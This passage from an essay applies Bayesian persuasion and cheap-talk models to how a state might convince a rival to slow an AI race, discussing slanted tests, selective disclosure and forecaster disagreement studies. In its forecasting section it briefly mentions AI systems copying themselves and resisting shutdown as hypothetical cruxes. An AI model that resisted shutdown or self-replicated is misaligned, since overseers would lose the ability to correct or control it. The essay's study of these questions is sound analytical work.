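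A rival that knows the test's design can't do worse on average by listening, but the slanted test doesn't help it either. With no evidence, it races in all 100 cases and is wrong in the 20 dangerous ones. With the slanted test, it slows down in all 20 dangerous cases and in 20 safe ones, so it is still wrong 20 times. A rival with a threshold of 0.5 considers racing in a dangerous case and slowing down in a safe one equally bad, so all of the gain goes to the sender. Full disclosure would have made the rival right every time.

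The rival would probably notice this and ask for a sharper test, or run its own. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that after an accusation the judge would gain from even a little more evidence, since she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Suppose the rival responds to each alarm by running the 80/10 test itself, and that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. It now slows down only if both tests raise an alarm, which happens in 18% of cases, 16% where the danger is real and 2% where it is not. The slanted test, which was supposed to slow the rival twice as often as full disclosure, now does so slightly less often.

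Matyskova (2018), cited by Kamenica, studies receivers who can spend resources to get more information after seeing the sender's. That option never helps the sender, who can do as well as possible with a test strong enough that the receiver doesn't check further. The United States and China both have plenty of researchers who could repeat an evaluation, so either country, as the sender, should probably aim well above the threshold.

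### When the sender does not know the threshold

The 25% calculation assumed that the sender knows the rival's threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.51, an alarm raises the rival's estimate only to 0.5, and the test never produces a slowdown. One government is unlikely to know another's threshold to within a percentage point.

The sender can easily allow for a small error of this kind by lowering the test's false-alarm rate a little. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that, except in special cases, a sender with slightly imprecise knowledge of the receiver's preferences can do almost as well as one with exact knowledge. If the sender knows only that the rival's threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, its best test has a false-alarm rate of one in six. An alarm then raises the rival's estimate to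 0.6, and the chance of a slowdown is 33% rather than 40%.

Their main counterexample is about a job candidate who wants a long-term contract from a recruiter who could also reject her or offer a short-term one. Even if he were sure she was qualified, the recruiter would be almost indifferent between the two contracts. If he very slightly prefers the short one, no evidence will get her the long one, and her expected payoff falls from 0.5 to below 0.1. A rival state might be in the recruiter's position if it can respond to danger either by stopping or by continuing and spending more on safety. If it slightly prefers the second response even when certain of the danger, no test will make it stop.

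Suppose the sender knows even less about the threshold, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The chance of a slowdown then equals the posterior, so its graph is a straight line instead of a step. At a posterior of 0.3, for example, there is a 30% chance that the threshold is 0.3 or lower. Since the average posterior is always 0.2, the average chance of a slowdown is also 0.2, whatever test the sender runs and even if it runs none.

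That result ignores the fact that the sender can see the rival racing with an estimate of 0.2, which means the rival's threshold must be above 0.2. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, the graph is flat up to 0.2 and then rises in a straight line. The graph is therefore convex, and full disclosure is the best test.

| What the sender knows about the threshold | Silence | Full disclosure | Test with 25% false alarms |
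|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| It is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| It is between 0.2 and 1 | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| It is between 0 and 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The figures are the chances of a slowdown. Full disclosure gives 20% in every row, because a rival that is certain of the danger slows down whatever its threshold. A slanted test relies on the sender knowing roughly where the threshold lies, so a sender that knows very little about its rival should disclose everything.

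These calculations assume the sender has a probability for each possible threshold. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, note that this kind of uncertainty reduces to the standard model, and they study a sender who lacks those probabilities. Their sender wants to limit its regret, the gap between what it achieves and what it could have achieved had it known the receiver's preferences. If it knows at least which states of the world make the receiver more willing to act, it can keep its regret to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. With a prior of 0.2, that guarantee is weak. The test that achieves it reports a graded level of danger instead of a simple alarm, and it would slow down a rival with a threshold of 0.5 only about 3% of the time.

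Kamenica's review reports a result by Kolotilin and colleagues (2017) on receivers with private information about their own preferences. In their model, the sender gains nothing by asking the receiver for that information and choosing what to reveal based on the answer. If the result carries over, a sender that doesn't know the rival's threshold loses little by being unable to ask about it, and may as well publish the same test for every type of rival.

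The straight-line result also covers a rival that can slow down by degrees. If it slows in proportion to its estimate of the risk, and the sender's payoff is proportional to the slowdown, every test again gives the sender the same average payoff. If each increase in the estimate slows the rival less than the one before, evidence can hurt the sender. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* includes a similar example, in which a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy and each improvement in the bureaucrat's expectations adds less effort than the last. When the two share a prior, no experiment helps the politician. Suppose the rival's slowdown were the square root of its estimate, on a scale where 1 is a complete stop. At an estimate of 0.2, it would slow by 0.45. Full disclosure would cut the average slowdown to 0.2, because the rival would stop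 completely in one case out of five and race at full speed in the other four.

### When the sender wants to leave some doubt

In 60% of cases, the best test in the simple model leaves the rival certain that racing is safe. The model assumes this doesn't hurt the sender, but a rival that had been racing nervously might now put much more money into the race. Suppose the sender's payoff falls by 0.5 whenever the rival's estimate is below 0.1. That test then gives the sender an average payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. The sender would do better with a test that sometimes misses a real danger. If the test catches 62.5% of dangers and has a false-alarm rate of 15.6%, an alarm still raises the rival's estimate to 0.5, no alarm lowers it to 0.1, and the sender's average payoff is 0.25.

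The sender may also want to avoid frightening the rival into sabotage. Suppose that a rival whose estimate reaches 0.8 attacks the sender's AI projects. The sender's payoff is 0 if the rival races, 1 if it slows down and −2 if it attacks. Full disclosure now yields

0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.4

which is worse than silence. The slanted test never takes the rival above 0.5, so it still yields 0.4. Full disclosure fails exactly when the danger is real, because it leaves the rival in no doubt about it.

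Under these assumptions, a more accurate test can leave the sender worse off. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and no missed dangers, an alarm raises the rival's risk estimate to 0.71, and the sender's expected payoff is 0.28. If the false-alarm rate is cut to 5%, an alarm raises the estimate to 0.83, the rival attacks, and the sender's expected payoff falls to −0.48. The rival's response to an alarm changes at a false-alarm rate of 6.25%, so the sender would need to know the estimate at which its rival attacks to avoid cutting the rate too far.

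Vagueness also works only if the rival has no other source of evidence. If the rival follows up each alarm with its own 80/10 test, as before, a second alarm raises its estimate to 0.89 and it attacks. That happens 18% of the time, and the rival keeps racing otherwise, so the sender's expected payoff is −0.36. If the sender had said nothing and the rival had run only its own test, an alarm would have raised its estimate only to 0.67. The rival would have slowed down 24% of the time and never attacked.

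## What if the two states start from different estimates of the danger?

No test can raise the rival's estimate on average if the two states start from the same estimate. But a sender that wants to frighten its rival probably starts with a higher one. Suppose the sender puts the probability that racing is dangerous at 0.6, while the rival still puts it at 0.2. Both know how the 80/10 test works, and each knows what the other believes.

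They agree that an alarm would take the rival to 0.67 and a quiet run to 0.05, but they disagree about how often the alarm will go off. The rival expects one 24% of the time, and the sender expects one more often:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

The sender's forecast of the rival's average estimate after the test is therefore

0.52 × 0.67 + 0.48 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37

The rival still expects its estimate to average 0.20 after a test, but that limit holds only from its own point of view. A sender that is more worried than the rival can expect any informative test to raise the rival's estimate on average.

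The rival can do the same sum about the sender. An alarm would take the sender from 0.60 to 0.92 and a quiet run would take it down to 0.25, so the rival expects the sender to end up at

0.24 × 0.92 + 0.76 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41

Each government expects the test to move the other's estimate toward its own, which might make a joint test easier to negotiate than it sounds. But they can't both be right, and the sender's 0.37 chance of stopping the rival depends on its 0.6 estimate of the danger. If the rival's estimate of 0.2 is better, the test will stop the rival about 24% of the time.

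Two rational governments that know each other's estimates may go on disagreeing because no experiments or historical records would force them to agree, as Alonso and Câmara suggest in their work on persuasion between parties with different priors. This fits loss of control rather well. Lasting disagreement is still a strong assumption, because if the rival suspected that the sender's estimate of 0.6 rested on secret evidence, it would treat the sender's worry as evidence and raise its own estimate before anyone ran a test.

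### How far each side expects the other to move

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that the pattern in this example is general. Each side expects evidence to move the other's average estimate towards its own prior, but not past it, and the more informative the test, the further it expects the other to move. They illustrate this with a common statistical model in which a person's new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the evidence. The sender's forecast is then

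rival's expected estimate = (1 − α) × rival's prior + α × sender's prior

where α is 0 for a worthless test and 1 for a test that reveals the truth. The two-outcome 80/10 test doesn't fit that model exactly, but the sender's forecast of 0.37 is about 43% of the way from 0.2 to 0.6. With full disclosure, the sender expects the rival to end up at 0.6 on average, the rival expects the sender to end up at 0.2, and both expect to agree completely.

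The theorem requires more alarming results to be relatively more likely the worse the danger is. It also requires the sender to be consistently more worried than the rival, meaning that the ratio of the sender's probability to the rival's rises with each step up in severity. Both conditions hold automatically when the only possibilities are dangerous and not dangerous.

It also follows that both sides expect a better test to leave them closer together, but a single result can still push them further apart. Suppose the rival starts at 0.02 instead of 0.2. An alarm from the 80/10 test raises the rival's estimate to 0.14 and the sender's from 0.6 to 0.92, so the gap between them grows from 0.58 to 0.78. The sender still expects the gap to shrink on average, to about 0.52, because the two estimates would be much closer if no alarm sounded.

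Alonso and Câmara's proof implies that, when the only possibilities are danger and safety, any test result multiplies both sides' odds of danger by the same number. These odds are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. The sender starts at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the rival at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the sender's odds are six times the rival's. After an alarm the odds are 12 and 2, and after a quiet run they are 1/3 and 1/18. The sender's odds stay six times the rival's whatever the test.

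Evidence strong enough to bring the rival to even odds would bring the sender to odds of six to one, or a probability of about 0.86. If test results wouldn't make the sender's own government at least that sure of the danger, they won't stop the rival.

### Conviction makes slanting less useful

The best slanted test catches every danger and raises a false alarm in 25% of safe cases. Its design depends only on the rival's prior and threshold, so it is the same whatever the sender believes. However, the sender's beliefs affect how much it expects to gain from using this test instead of full disclosure.

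| Sender's estimate of the danger | Chance of a slowdown with full disclosure | Chance with 25% false alarms | Gain from slanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 25 points |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 points |

If the sender shares the rival's 0.2 estimate of the danger, slanting doubles the chance of a slowdown that the sender expects, from 20% to 40%. If the sender's estimate is 0.6, slanting raises that chance only from 60% to 70%, because the sender already expects the truth to frighten the rival. False alarms can raise the chance of a slowdown only in the 40% of cases that this sender thinks are safe.

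A ten-point gain may not be worth the risk that the rival's threshold is slightly higher than 0.5. Suppose the sender isn't sure that 0.5 is enough, but is sure that the rival would slow down if it knew the danger was real. A sender that estimates the danger at 0.2 should slant the test if it is more than 50% confident that 0.5 is enough. A sender at 0.6 needs to be more than 86% confident, because at 86% a slanted test slows the rival with probability 0.70 × 0.86, or about 0.60, which is no better than an accurate test.

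If the rival follows up every slanted alarm with its own 80/10 test, the sender at 0.6 expects a slowdown 49% of the time, compared with 60% under full disclosure. For a sender at 0.2, the two designs did almost equally well with the same follow-up. A government that believes its own warning therefore has good reason to publish the most informative test it can find. The sender with the most to gain from slanting is the one in the top row of the table, which thinks there is no danger and wants the rival to fall behind.

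Conviction also changes the result for a rival that slows down in proportion to its estimate, where no test helps a sender that shares its prior. A sender at 0.6 expects an average slowdown of 0.2 from silence, 0.37 from the 80/10 test and 0.6 from full disclosure. Alonso and Câmara prove that full disclosure is the best test in this case, provided the sender is more worried in the consistent sense above. Even if the slowdown is the square root of the rival's estimate, where full disclosure backfired for a sender at 0.2, a sender at 0.6 expects it to raise the average from 0.45 to 0.6. (A test that missed one danger in twenty would do slightly better still, about 0.62, because a quiet run would leave the rival with a little doubt.)

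### A sender that is less worried than its rival

Alonso and Câmara call a receiver a "skeptic" if the sender would prefer it to share the sender's beliefs, and a "believer" otherwise. In the AI race, a believer would be a rival that already fears AI more than the sender does. If there are only two possible levels of danger and the rival slows in proportion to its estimate, a sender facing a believer should keep quiet, because it expects honest evidence to lower the rival's estimate.

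A state can usually get around this when there are three possible outcomes. Alonso and Câmara's example of the politician and the bureaucrat is easy to adapt. Suppose racing might be harmless (a harm score of 1), cause an accident that engineers can contain (1.5) or end in loss of control (2), and the rival slows down in proportion to the score it expects.

| | Harmless (1) | Containable accident (1.5) | Loss of control (2) | Expected score |
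|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Sender | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

The sender expects full disclosure to bring the rival down to 1.1. But it could run a test that reveals only whether the truth is the containable accident. If it is, the rival's expected score falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the rival is left weighing "harmless" against "loss of control", finds the second five times as likely, and moves up to 1.83. The sender thinks there is a 90% chance of this result, so it expects an average of

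0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8

which is higher than the 1.7 it started from. Nobody has lied. Both governments learn that the danger is not a containable accident, and the sender concludes that AI is almost certainly harmless while the rival concludes that it is probably a catastrophe. This test breaks Kartik and colleagues' condition on results, because one result covers both the best case and the worst.

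Alonso and Câmara show that when there are at least three possibilities and the rival's action depends smoothly on its average estimate, then for almost any pair of priors, some test benefits the sender, even if the two states' interests are directly opposed. In practice, the sender would have to know the probability the rival assigns to each level of danger, which is hard to learn about another government. Still, the result gives a rival reason to be wary of research that rules out only the moderate outcomes.

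### When they disagree about what the test measures

All of this assumes that the two sides agree on the 80% and the 10%. Alonso and Câmara call such a test "commonly understood". If the two sides disagree on those figures, the ratio between their odds is no longer fixed, so the sender cannot work out the rival's reaction from its own.

More testing may not bring the two states' estimates together. Well-known theorems show that people who agree on how likely each result is, given the truth, will end up with the same beliefs after enough results. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this depends heavily on the assumption that they agree on those likelihoods. Even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how the test behaves can leave a large disagreement that never goes away.

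A made-up case shows how. Suppose researchers run the 80/10 test thousands of times, and the alarm goes off in 40% of runs. Nobody predicted that. Either the danger is real and the test misses more than its designers thought, or the danger isn't real and the test gives more false alarms than they thought. Both governments had considered such faults very unlikely. But the sender had thought missed dangers ten times as likely as excess false alarms, and the rival had thought the reverse. Their odds of danger are now

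sender: 1.5 × 10 = 15, or a probability of 0.94

rival: 0.25 × 1/10 = 0.025, or a probability of 0.02

The two states' estimates started 0.4 apart and are now 0.92 apart, although both states saw the same data. The chance they had assigned to a faulty test cancels out, whether it was one in a hundred or one in a million, so only the ratio between the probabilities of the two kinds of fault matters.

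The smaller their doubts were, the less they would have expected a result like 40%. If the alarm rate had settled at 80% or 10%, small doubts would have made little difference. Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when a small uncertainty does serious damage, so lasting disagreement isn't inevitable. But evaluations of AI systems are new, and results that fit nobody's expectations seem quite likely. The two governments would do well to settle in advance what they would conclude from an odd result, as well as from an alarm.

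### Forecasters who tried to change each other's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies of how much people who disagree about AI risk can change each other's views. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

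Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and much more contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

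The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics had a reading list and question sessions with experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other's arguments well.

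Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse) hardly converged:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six put the change down to how seriously governments and the public were taking AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

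This is consistent with Kartik and colleagues' theorem, which is about what each side expects from an informative test, because arguments are often not very informative. The concerned participants would presumably have made the same case for worry whether or not the danger was real, so it gave the sceptics little reason to update. The sceptics said they generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would have updated on real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

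The size of the gap also matters. To reach an estimate of 50%, the rival in the running example needs evidence that is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. The median sceptic, who starts at 0.1%, would need evidence about a thousand times as likely. Three independent alarms from the 80/10 test would raise the sceptic's estimate to 34%, and a fourth would raise it to 80%.

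### The questions that divided them

The second study mainly aimed to find "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Participants and organisers proposed about 250, and the institute collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

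That is a small effect for one of the best questions they could find, but the earlier p / t limit partly explains it. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

The most informative questions for the concerned group were also mostly about alignment research, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A worried sender that shared whatever had frightened its own scientists might therefore choose the wrong evidence. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that a rival's own scientists may be more persuasive than the sender's.

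Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that participants read the same question differently. If told that an AI system had resisted being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture something harmless that technically fit the description. This is a milder form of the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, and a better test won't solve it unless both sides agree on what counts as resisting shutdown.

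Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. A rival state could likewise accept that AI is dangerous and keep racing because it thinks the danger is centuries away. The sender would then need evidence about how soon the danger could arrive.

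People with low estimates of the danger can still have a low tolerance for risk. One sceptic called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another thought the right policy was the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In the running example, these people would have a very low action threshold, and they might support slowing down without changing their estimates.

The institute picked these small groups for their disagreement, and none of the participants was deciding for a government. Nobody could score their forecasts about 2100 for decades, so they had little to lose by holding firm. But it isn't unusual for opponents to keep their views after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and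 41% said it was complicated.

There is little evidence on whether the forecasters have changed their estimates since 2023. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. That number may not be reliable, because this is a secondary account and some of its other figures conflict with the institute's own. Even if it is right, the faster progress may not have brought the two groups' risk estimates much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, so a sceptic could accept that AI was advancing faster than expected and still think a catastrophe unlikely. A state that reached the same conclusion might decide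 that the prize was closer and race harder.

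## Why would the rival discount the warning?

A rival might accept that the 80/10 test works as claimed and still doubt the government reporting the alarm, because the rival knows that the government gains from its slowdown. How much the rival discounts the warning depends on whether it can check the evidence and on what the government could have left out.

### When the warning is only words

Suppose the sender's foreign minister announces that racing is dangerous but offers no evidence. A racing sender benefits if the rival pauses, whether or not the sender fears AI, so if the announcement worked, worried and unworried senders would both make it. The rival would therefore hear the same warning whether or not the danger is real, and its estimate would stay at 0.2, as it would after a test that always raised an alarm.

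A sincere minister is no better off than a cynical one, because the rival has no way to tell them apart.

Words can carry information if the sender wants different things in different circumstances. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender and a receiver whose interests only partly agree. They found that the sender reveals only which range the truth lies in. Suppose the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rival wants to slow down by exactly that amount, while the sender wants it to slow down by 0.1 more. If the rival took figures at face value, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.6, and the rival would soon stop trusting exact figures.

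A vaguer report can still be credible. The sender can say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The rival then slows by the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees a danger of 0.2 wants a slowdown of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "low". If the sender wanted a slowdown at least 0.25 larger than the rival did, even a two-word report would not be credible. In general, as Crawford and Sobel show, talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

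*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a model adapted by the economist Jeremy Stein, in which the US Federal Reserve can make credible claims about its future policy as long as they aren't completely precise. But if a government wants its rival to stop regardless of how great the danger is, the two share no interest on this question, and even a vague warning won't work.

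### A rival with more than two options

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) examines a sender like this one, which cares only about what the receiver does. The paper proves that talk helps such a sender only if some way of revealing information would leave the sender better off after every possible message. No such way exists in the running example, because the rival's estimate has to average 0.2. At least one message must therefore leave the estimate at 0.2 or below, where the rival races. As a result, talk never slows this rival, whereas the best test the sender can commit to slows it 40% of the time.

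Talk can help the sender more when the rival has a third option. Lipnowski and Ravid give the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, and their numbers can be used here. Suppose the rival already accepts that something is wrong, and thinks it equally likely that extra safety work would fix it or that only slowing down would. It adopts a remedy if it is more than 75% sure that the remedy is the right one, is indifferent at exactly 75%, and otherwise keeps racing. The sender's payoff is 0 if the rival keeps racing, 1 if it adds safety work and 2 if it slows down.

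If the rival believed everything it heard, the sender would always recommend slowing down. The sender can gain credibility by making its favourite message less reliable, which Lipnowski and Ravid call "degrading self-serving information". It says "slow down" whenever that is the right remedy, and also in a third of the cases where safety work would be enough. On hearing it, the rival is exactly 75% sure that slowing down is right, and does so half the time. Saying "slow down" now gives the sender an average payoff of 1, compared with 0 for silence. Saying "add safety work" also gives it 1, so it has no reason to misuse either message.

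A committed sender could give the rival exactly the same information and get a payoff of 1.67. The rival could slow down whenever it was advised to, because the sender couldn't overuse the recommendation. Without commitment, the rival has to ignore good advice half the time to keep the sender honest.

*Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that an expert with an obvious bias can still communicate credibly by comparing one dimension of a problem with another. For example, a sender that wants the rival to worry more might gain equally from worry about AI systems that copy themselves and worry about systems that resist shutdown. The rival can then believe a statement that the first is the bigger problem, even though it would ignore a statement that both are terrible.

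These results are fragile because the sender must be exactly indifferent between its messages. If a slowdown were worth 2.1 to the sender instead of 2, and the rival still slowed half the time, the sender would recommend slowing down whatever the truth. According to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023), Diehl and Kuzmics found that no informative talk survives in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's kind of model once the receiver is unsure of the sender's preferences. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that with two possible states, only some of the informative outcomes survive if the sender's preferences depend even slightly on the truth. Governments are usually unsure how their rivals weigh one concession against another, so a persuader shouldn't rely much on this kind of talk.

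### What the rival learns from silence

Verifiable evidence removes the risk of invented alarms, but the sender can still hide reassuring results. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a reason to think that hiding them won't work. Suppose a seller has a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and he can keep quiet about the number but can't lie about it. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six. The seller may as well tell the whole truth.

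*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". A rival with this attitude would assume that any result the sender withheld was reassuring. If the sender reported that an AI system had scored "at least 60" on a 100-point scale of dangerous behaviour, the rival would assume the score was exactly 60.

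Milgrom's argument requires that the buyer be able to verify both the data and the claim "I have reported everything I know". A government can't easily prove that claim to another government. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that their firms could safely release. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), one answer is that a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news.

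Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the sender holds conclusive evidence, one way or the other, and knows that the sender publishes only alarming results. In 100 cases, 20 are dangerous. The sender has proof in 12 of those and publishes it, and it says nothing in the other 8. It also says nothing in all 80 safe cases, either because it has no evidence or because it is hiding proof of safety. Silence therefore puts the rival in a group of 88 cases, of which 8 are dangerous:

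posterior after silence = 8 / 88 ≈ 0.09

The rival's estimate of the risk has fallen from 0.20 to 0.09 although the sender has told it nothing, so the next warning will have less effect. An alarm from the 80/10 test would now raise the estimate only to 0.44, which isn't enough to make the rival slow down.

The effect is larger if the rival thinks highly of the sender's laboratories. Silence lowers the rival's estimate to 0.02 if it thinks the sender would have conclusive evidence 90% of the time, but only to 0.18 if it thinks the chance is 10%. A state known for testing its AI systems thoroughly might therefore reassure its rival by publishing nothing.

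The sender may also withhold an alarming result for an innocent reason, such as to avoid revealing what its systems can do. If the sender keeps half of its alarming evidence secret for such reasons, silence lowers the rival's estimate only to 0.15. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats every such reason as a cost that the sender knows and the receiver has to guess, and its model includes the case of a sender that may have no evidence. Disclosure becomes more common as these costs fall, so a rival should infer more from silence about a result that the sender had little innocent reason to withhold.

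The same logic applies to the age of a result. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a sender whose observation is exact but may be out of date. When proving the date is costly, only senders with sufficiently fresh observations prove it. AI systems change quickly, so a rival would have good reason to assume an undated test result is old.

### One alarm out of how many tests?

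A sender that can't forge an alarm can still repeat a test until it gets one, as in the earlier example of five runs. If the rival knows that the sender ran ten independent 80/10 tests and publishes only alarms, the chance that a safe world supplies at least one alarm, and the rival's estimate after seeing one, are

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

posterior = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65) ≈ 0.28

The more tests the sender ran, the less one published alarm tells the rival.

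| Tests run | Chance of at least one alarm if racing is safe | Rival's estimate after one published alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.28 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.22 |

Two hidden runs are enough to bring the rival's estimate below the action threshold. *The Waves and the Sigmas* (2016), a paper on claimed discoveries in physics, gives the general rule that nobody can draw valid conclusions from a statistical result without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose which to report.

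The 0.28 estimate assumes the rival knows only that there was at least one alarm. If the rival knew that the sender published every alarm, one alarm out of ten would be strong evidence of safety, because a dangerous world would have produced about eight. The rival's estimate would fall to less than three in a million. With full reporting, this rival would slow down only if at least five of the ten tests raised alarms.

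Most readers of a long safety report have time for only a few results, a case Milgrom also analysed. His buyer can take in only a limited number of the seller's observations, so the seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the rival can take in two of the ten results and both are alarms, its estimate rises to 0.49. If it can take in three and all are alarms, it rises to 0.78. A sender that can show several results can therefore raise the rival's estimate even if the rival suspects cherry-picking, provided that all the results it shows are alarms.

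Usually the rival won't know how many tests the sender ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies this situation. A sender first runs an experiment that the receiver can see, then may run more in private and disclose whichever results it likes. The receiver has a "naive" belief, based only on the disclosed results, and a more suspicious one that allows for what the sender may have hidden. In the running example, if the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender ran ten tests instead of one, a published alarm moves its estimate of the risk to 0.37. The rival keeps racing if it thinks that chance is more than about 20%.

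Suspicion can undo the effect of an alarm even when both sides watched the test. Suppose the alarm raises the rival's estimate of AI risk to 0.67, and the rival is sure that the sender then repeated the test privately and would have published a second alarm. If the sender publishes nothing, the rival concludes that the second test raised no alarm and lowers its estimate to 0.31.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, which ten runs on the same AI system may not be. If the system always behaves the same way, the sender learns no more from ten runs than from one, and the hidden runs don't matter. The rival would need to know a good deal about the test to tell which situation it was in.

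### Does a racing sender believe its own warning?

Rivals also look at the sender's conduct. They reason that leaders who really thought racing would probably end in catastrophe would have stopped, so a sender that keeps racing must not believe its own warning.

How strongly racing suggests that the sender is insincere depends on how likely a sincere sender would be to race. Suppose an insincere sender always races, and the rival initially gives the sender a 50% chance of being sincere. Seeing the sender race lowers that probability to 9% if a sincere sender would race 10% of the time, but only to 44% if a sincere sender would race 80% of the time.

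Several models of the race point to the second case. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, states that believe in the danger still deploy their systems "as if the risk were not there". In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the competitor that is behind always races, and the leader may race some distance above the safety threshold before it pauses. An observer could mistake either for a competitor that doesn't intend to slow. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a sender slightly behind a racing rival keeps racing until its own estimate of the danger reaches 0.67.

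The reply is weaker when the sender is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a small lead should pause once its estimate of the danger reaches 0.22, even if its rival keeps racing. So a leader that says the danger is 0.6 and keeps racing is either exaggerating or reasoning differently from the model. Likewise, a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model that never paused would show that it thought the hazard was below the level at which only pacing survives.

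*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, while admitting some uncertainty, that the incentives favour racing only if one's opponent also races, and that an opponent is much less likely to race against someone who holds back. A rival that accepted this argument would wonder why a sender that feared AI hadn't at least tried to hold back. But the sender may not accept the argument. A sincere warning can also come from a laboratory or institute in a state whose leaders have decided to race, because the people who warn may not be the people who decide. Tan notes that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI laboratories in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

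The sender's sincerity matters only when the rival has to take its word for something. If the rival's own engineers can reproduce a failure, the evidence is just as strong whether or not the sender has stopped developing AI.

### A warning with two audiences

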